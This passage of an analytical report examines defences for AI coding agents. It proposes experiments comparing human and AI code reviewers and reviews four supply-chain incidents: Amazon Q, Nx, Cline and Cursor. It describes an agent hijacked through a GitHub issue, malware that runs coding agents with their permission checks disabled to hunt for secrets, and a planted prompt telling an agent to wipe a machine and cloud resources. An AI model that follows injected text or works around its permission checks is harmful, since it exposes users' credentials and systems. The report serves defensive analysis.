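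The evidence for this division is fairly strong for commands, where the difference between people and the classifier was very large. It is mostly indirect for code, because studies of people and studies of models used different faults. Claude Code's 16 rejections out of 17 can't be compared with the 3 to 61 percent of developers who found Braz and colleagues' planted flaws. The model could search the project for a past fix, while the developers had one change and, in some cases, no reason to think about security.

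### An experiment that would compare them fairly

A fair comparison of human and AI reviewers would give both the same code changes and the same information, including the user's request and access to the project's history. *SEVRA-BENCH* is a starting point because it measures how often AI reviewers approve malicious pull requests when the attacker controls both the code and the text. Each pull request is built from a real commit that fixed a vulnerability. The comparison would also need human reviewers, harmless pull requests, and new weaknesses that a reviewer can't find by looking up an old fix. Some of the harmful changes should come from agents that the researchers have hijacked in a test environment.

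Four arrangements are worth comparing:

- a person alone
- a model alone
- a person who receives the model's comments at the start
- a person who receives them after finishing their own review

The researchers would count a harmful change as caught only if the reviewer identified the harmful part. They would also report how many harmless changes each arrangement rejected and how long it took. If a model's strictness can be adjusted, they should first set it to reject as many harmless changes as people do, then compare catch rates.

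The reviewers should work on a project they know and have something to lose, such as a bonus that depends on both finishing the work and keeping harmful changes out. Harmful changes would have to be rare, because people who expect one in every batch will search harder than they would at work. The experiment would therefore need many reviews. If 1 percent of the changes were harmful, 10,000 reviews would include only 100 harmful changes, enough to estimate a catch rate of around 50 percent to within about 10 percentage points. At 42 minutes each, the average for unaided reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' study, those reviews would take 7,000 hours for a single arrangement. Raising the share of harmful changes to 5 percent would cut the work to 1,400 hours but make reviewers somewhat more alert.

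A better test of command approval would be cheaper because it could reuse Anthropic's design, which hides a single dangerous prompt in a long session. An independent group could repeat the test with developers working on their own projects, again changing only the text of the prompt. The group would include commands that look like ordinary setup steps and record how many harmless commands the developers and the classifier each reject.

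## Would checking the code have prevented the damage in real incidents?

Four well-documented attacks on users of coding tools took place between July 2025 and October 2026. Only one involved harmful code that passed through a repository where an ordinary review could have stopped it. In the other three, attackers used stolen credentials to put their software directly where users download it. Prompt injection probably gave the attackers access in only one of the four attacks, the one on Cline.

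### A harmful commit in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), available as a Visual Studio Code editor extension. In July 2025, someone obtained an access token for the extension's public repository and committed their own code. The next release automatically included that code, according to AWS's security bulletin (2025).

JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes the addition as a function that started Amazon's command-line agent with a prompt to wipe the developer's machine and cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) uses the term "prompt injection", which fits only loosely because, although the agent would have followed the attacker's instructions, the attacker got in with a token and didn't have to mislead a model. The agent would also have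 received the prompt as if the user had typed it, so training a model to distrust tool results wouldn't have made it distrust this prompt.

According to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*, the code entered the repository on 13 July and reached users on 17 July in version 1.84.0. Researchers warned about it on 23 July. AWS found that a syntax error had kept the code from running, and said the code had not changed customers' systems. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

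Of the four incidents, this one best supports the case for code review. The project had four days to find the commit before release, and a reviewer would have needed no security training to object to a plain English instruction to delete everything. Static analysis might well have missed the prompt because it was fixed text. A rule requiring a second person's approval would have helped only if the stolen token couldn't bypass it. The release process could also have refused any commit that nobody had approved.

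### Nx and Cline packages published with stolen tokens

Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, had 4.6 million weekly downloads from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). According to BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package*, the project added a vulnerable GitHub workflow on 21 August 2025. Attackers then opened a pull request with a crafted title, which the workflow treated as part of a command, and obtained the project's npm publishing token. This was ordinary code injection into a script, whereas the hostile title in the Comment and Control demonstration misled a model.

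The attackers used the token to publish eight malicious versions. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the versions appeared on 26 August and stayed up for just over five hours. A script that ran during installation collected access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on the machine, and started them with their permission checks off to search for more sensitive files. The malware uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories.

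Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* calls the use of local agents a new discovery method and says the attackers stole thousands of developers' credentials. A personal blog post, *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), gives second-hand figures of 2,180 GitHub accounts, 7,200 exposed repositories and 2,349 verified credentials. The agents made the search easier, but the malware was already running with the developer's privileges and could have searched without the agents. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* says the malicious versions are no longer on npm and advises anyone who installed one to replace their credentials immediately.

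Checking Nx's workflow file could have prevented the whole attack, because static analysis can trace untrusted text into a command. But the project had only five days to find the flaw. Once the attackers had the publishing token, they could release packages that never passed through Nx's repository.

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, did involve injecting a model. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a workflow in which Claude ran with broad privileges to sort new issues. Between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could use an issue to take control of Claude in that workflow. Claude couldn't publish a release itself, but it could tamper with a cache of files that the project's workflows share to save time. When the workflow that publishes Cline's nightly versions loaded the altered files, an attacker could steal that workflow's publishing tokens,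 which also worked for normal releases.

On 17 February, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* attributes the release to the prompt injection. If so, the attacker still had a working token eight days after the injection route had closed. A project that removes a vulnerable workflow therefore also has to replace every credential an attacker could have reached through it.

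The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the package was available for about eight hours and that Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Fewer people than that probably downloaded it, because automated builds can download the same package many times. Cline revoked the token, removed the triage workflow, and switched to a publishing method in which the release pipeline proves its identity each time, so there is no long-lived token to steal.

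A review of Cline's source code would have found nothing, because the attacker published version 2.3.0 from outside the normal pipeline. StepSecurity points out that this version lacked provenance, a signed record that links a package to its source code and build. Cline's legitimate releases had this record, so an installer that required it would have refused the attacker's version.

### A poisoned extension under Anthropic's name

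On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the copies had the real extension's identifier, so they looked like a normal update. Cursor says at most 5,000 users may have received one.

The attack began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that ran AI models for Cursor. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code* reports that the key gave access to a store of coding-agent session records, mostly from 2025. Some records contained credentials that nobody had removed, and the attacker used these to enter Cursor's internal services. There the attacker obtained another credential, which let them replace the extension in the marketplace's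 cache.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an attack that did not involve prompt injection. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, without any action by the user. It added the attacker's login key to the machine and tried to open a connection for remote control. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials. Cursor said errors in the malware and missing administrator rights had prevented remote logins on most Windows and macOS machines.

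Early reports said that Open VSX, the public marketplace where Cursor gets its extensions, had also served the malicious version. Cursor later said that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's own extension had been compromised. Reviewing Anthropic's source code would therefore not have helped, but comparing the file in Cursor's cache with the one Anthropic published should have revealed the change. The agents affected by Plugin4Shell lacked a similar check.

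Cursor took the marketplace offline and rebuilt it, replaced the exposed credentials, cut off Fireworks' access and moved its model traffic to other providers. Uninstalling the extension was not enough, because the backdoor ran separately. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Cursor advised users to isolate the machine and replace every credential on it.

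### Where each defence would probably have acted

The table compares the four incidents with the four defences. The entries are judgements based on how each attack worked, since nobody has repeated the attacks with these defences in place.

| Incident | Scanning what the agent reads | Resistant model and action checks | Limits on access | Checks on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Unlikely. The prompt would have arrived as the user's own request | Possibly. Mass deletion is easy to recognise | Probably. A narrower repository token, or an agent without permission to delete cloud resources | Probably. A reviewer could have read the prompt before release |
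| Nx | No. The hostile title went to a script | Very little. The malware turned off the agents' permission checks and also stole data itself | Probably. Developers could install packages in a sandbox without keys | Only beforehand, by finding the flaw in the workflow |
| Cline | Possibly. The hostile text was in an issue | Possibly. Sorting issues gives an agent no reason to alter build files | Probably. The triage agent could have run without access to the shared cache | Not at merge. A provenance check at installation would probably have worked |
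| Cursor's marketplace | No. There was no injection to find | No. The malware didn't need a model | Probably. A narrower key for Fireworks, and no credentials in stored sessions | Not by source review. Comparing the served file with Anthropic's would probably have worked |

Limits on access work best because every attacker needed a credential that could change or publish software. However, many of these limits apply to release systems and suppliers. A developer who ran Claude Code in a sandbox would still have been exposed to the poisoned extension, because the editor loaded it outside the sandbox.

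How much a code check can prevent depends largely on when the harm happens. Once an agent or a malicious package has sent out a key, a later review can't take it back. The owner can only replace the key and look for signs that someone has used it. Credentials recorded mostly in 2025, in the sessions behind the Cursor attack, were still useful to an attacker in the autumn of 2026.

Harmful code usually goes through a commit, a merge, a release and an installation before it reaches users. A check at any of these steps could stop it, unless the attacker can skip that step. Merge rules could have stopped the Amazon Q commit, but the Nx and Cline attackers had tokens that let them publish a release without a commit or merge. Projects therefore need to check where a package came from as well as what is in the repository.

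Checks on generated code are best suited to stopping attacks in which a hijacked agent writes a backdoor into a project and gets it merged. None of the four attackers did this, so the incidents are weak evidence about how well the checks would stop such an attack.

### What OX Security counted

OX Security, a company that sells software security products, took a much broader approach in its November 2026 report, *Plug and Pray*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, it analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October. They came from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills. OX flagged suspicious components and recorded what was wrong with them:

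| Finding | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

OX also found that 44 percent of the skills contained instructions for agents to send data out. These results support scanning a skill's prose as well as its scripts, because a tool that looks only for code that runs on installation would have missed all the flagged skills.

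But the percentages don't show how common malicious components are, because they are shares of the components OX flagged, not of the total of 542,207. For MCP servers, 22 percent could be 22 out of 100 flagged servers or 2,200 out of 10,000. Like a skill scanner's warning, a flag doesn't prove there was an attack. The survey also doesn't show how many people installed the components or lost anything.

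OX could identify a source owner for 70 percent of MCP servers, compared with 93 percent of npm packages. It also reported that 67 percent of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can verify the code. It found that 82 percent were malicious in the first version it observed, though this figure presumably covers only servers that OX had judged malicious. Comparing new and old versions of those servers would reveal little, because there was never a clean version.

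Companies also disagree about what counts as a security problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes an OX report from April 2026 that claimed a "critical, systemic" vulnerability in MCP, with up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Anthropic dismissed it as "expected behavior". OX sells protection against such risks, and Anthropic created the protocol, so each has an interest in its own definition.

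### Is the damage small or just undisclosed?

The known damage from prompt injection is small. Prompt injection probably gave the attackers access in only one of the four incidents, Cline, where they installed an unwanted program on at most a few thousand machines. Plate (2026), in *Supply chain attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, considered the overall impact low. Ordinary malware has done more harm. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes a developer who lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency in 2025 after installing a fake extension that contained a conventional data-stealing program and needed no language model.

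However, luck kept the damage down in several of these cases. A syntax error stopped the code in Amazon Q, and faults in the Cursor malware kept the attacker out of most machines. The person who published the Cline package could have installed something much worse than OpenClaw. Khan estimated that the same weakness could have put malware on millions of developers' machines. A team that relies on the low losses so far is assuming that future attackers will make similar mistakes or show similar restraint.

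Disclosure is also slow and incomplete. AWS acknowledged the problem almost a week after the code became available, according to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, and McLaughlin criticised the delay in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*. Cursor announced the poisoned extension within a day but took about three weeks to publish how the attacker had got in. Public databases don't necessarily supply the missing details. For example, the AI Incident Database entry on Nx reproduces Snyk's blog post.

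Some of the known cases also have uncertain victim counts. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covers an August 2026 finding by Zenity Labs that attackers had copied popular skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but the download count doesn't measure how many people lost credentials. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* describes the Cursor attack as part of "Black October", the security company Wiz's name for a series of attacks on AI developer platforms. The attackers wanted credentials, and victims may not notice such a theft until someone uses the stolen credentials.

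A lack of reports doesn't prove that there is a lot of hidden damage. Large attacks are hard to conceal, and researchers noticed the malicious Nx packages within hours. But that malware posted the data it stole in public repositories. An injection that quietly sent one company's key to one attacker would leave far fewer traces, and the company might record the incident as ordinary credential theft. The evidence therefore supports a fairly confident claim that prompt injection hasn't yet caused a publicly visible disaster for users of coding agents, but only a much weaker claim that it has caused little harm overall.

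Better data would have to come mainly from the companies that run the agents. Anthropic and OpenAI could report how many sessions they examined, in how many of them the agent acted on injected text, and what happened next. For each confirmed case, investigators would need to record what the agent had read, which credentials it could reach, whether any data was sent out, and whether harmful code was merged or released. They should count affected machines or accounts separately from downloads.

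Those reports would still miss attacks that the companies' own detectors didn't catch. An independent group could check a random sample of sessions, with safeguards for private code. If it found no successful injection in 30,000 sessions, the upper limit on the true rate would be about one in 10,000. At that limit, a service with a million sessions a day could have up to 100 of them hijacked. Investigators would then need to know how many of those hijacked sessions had access to valuable secrets or could publish software.
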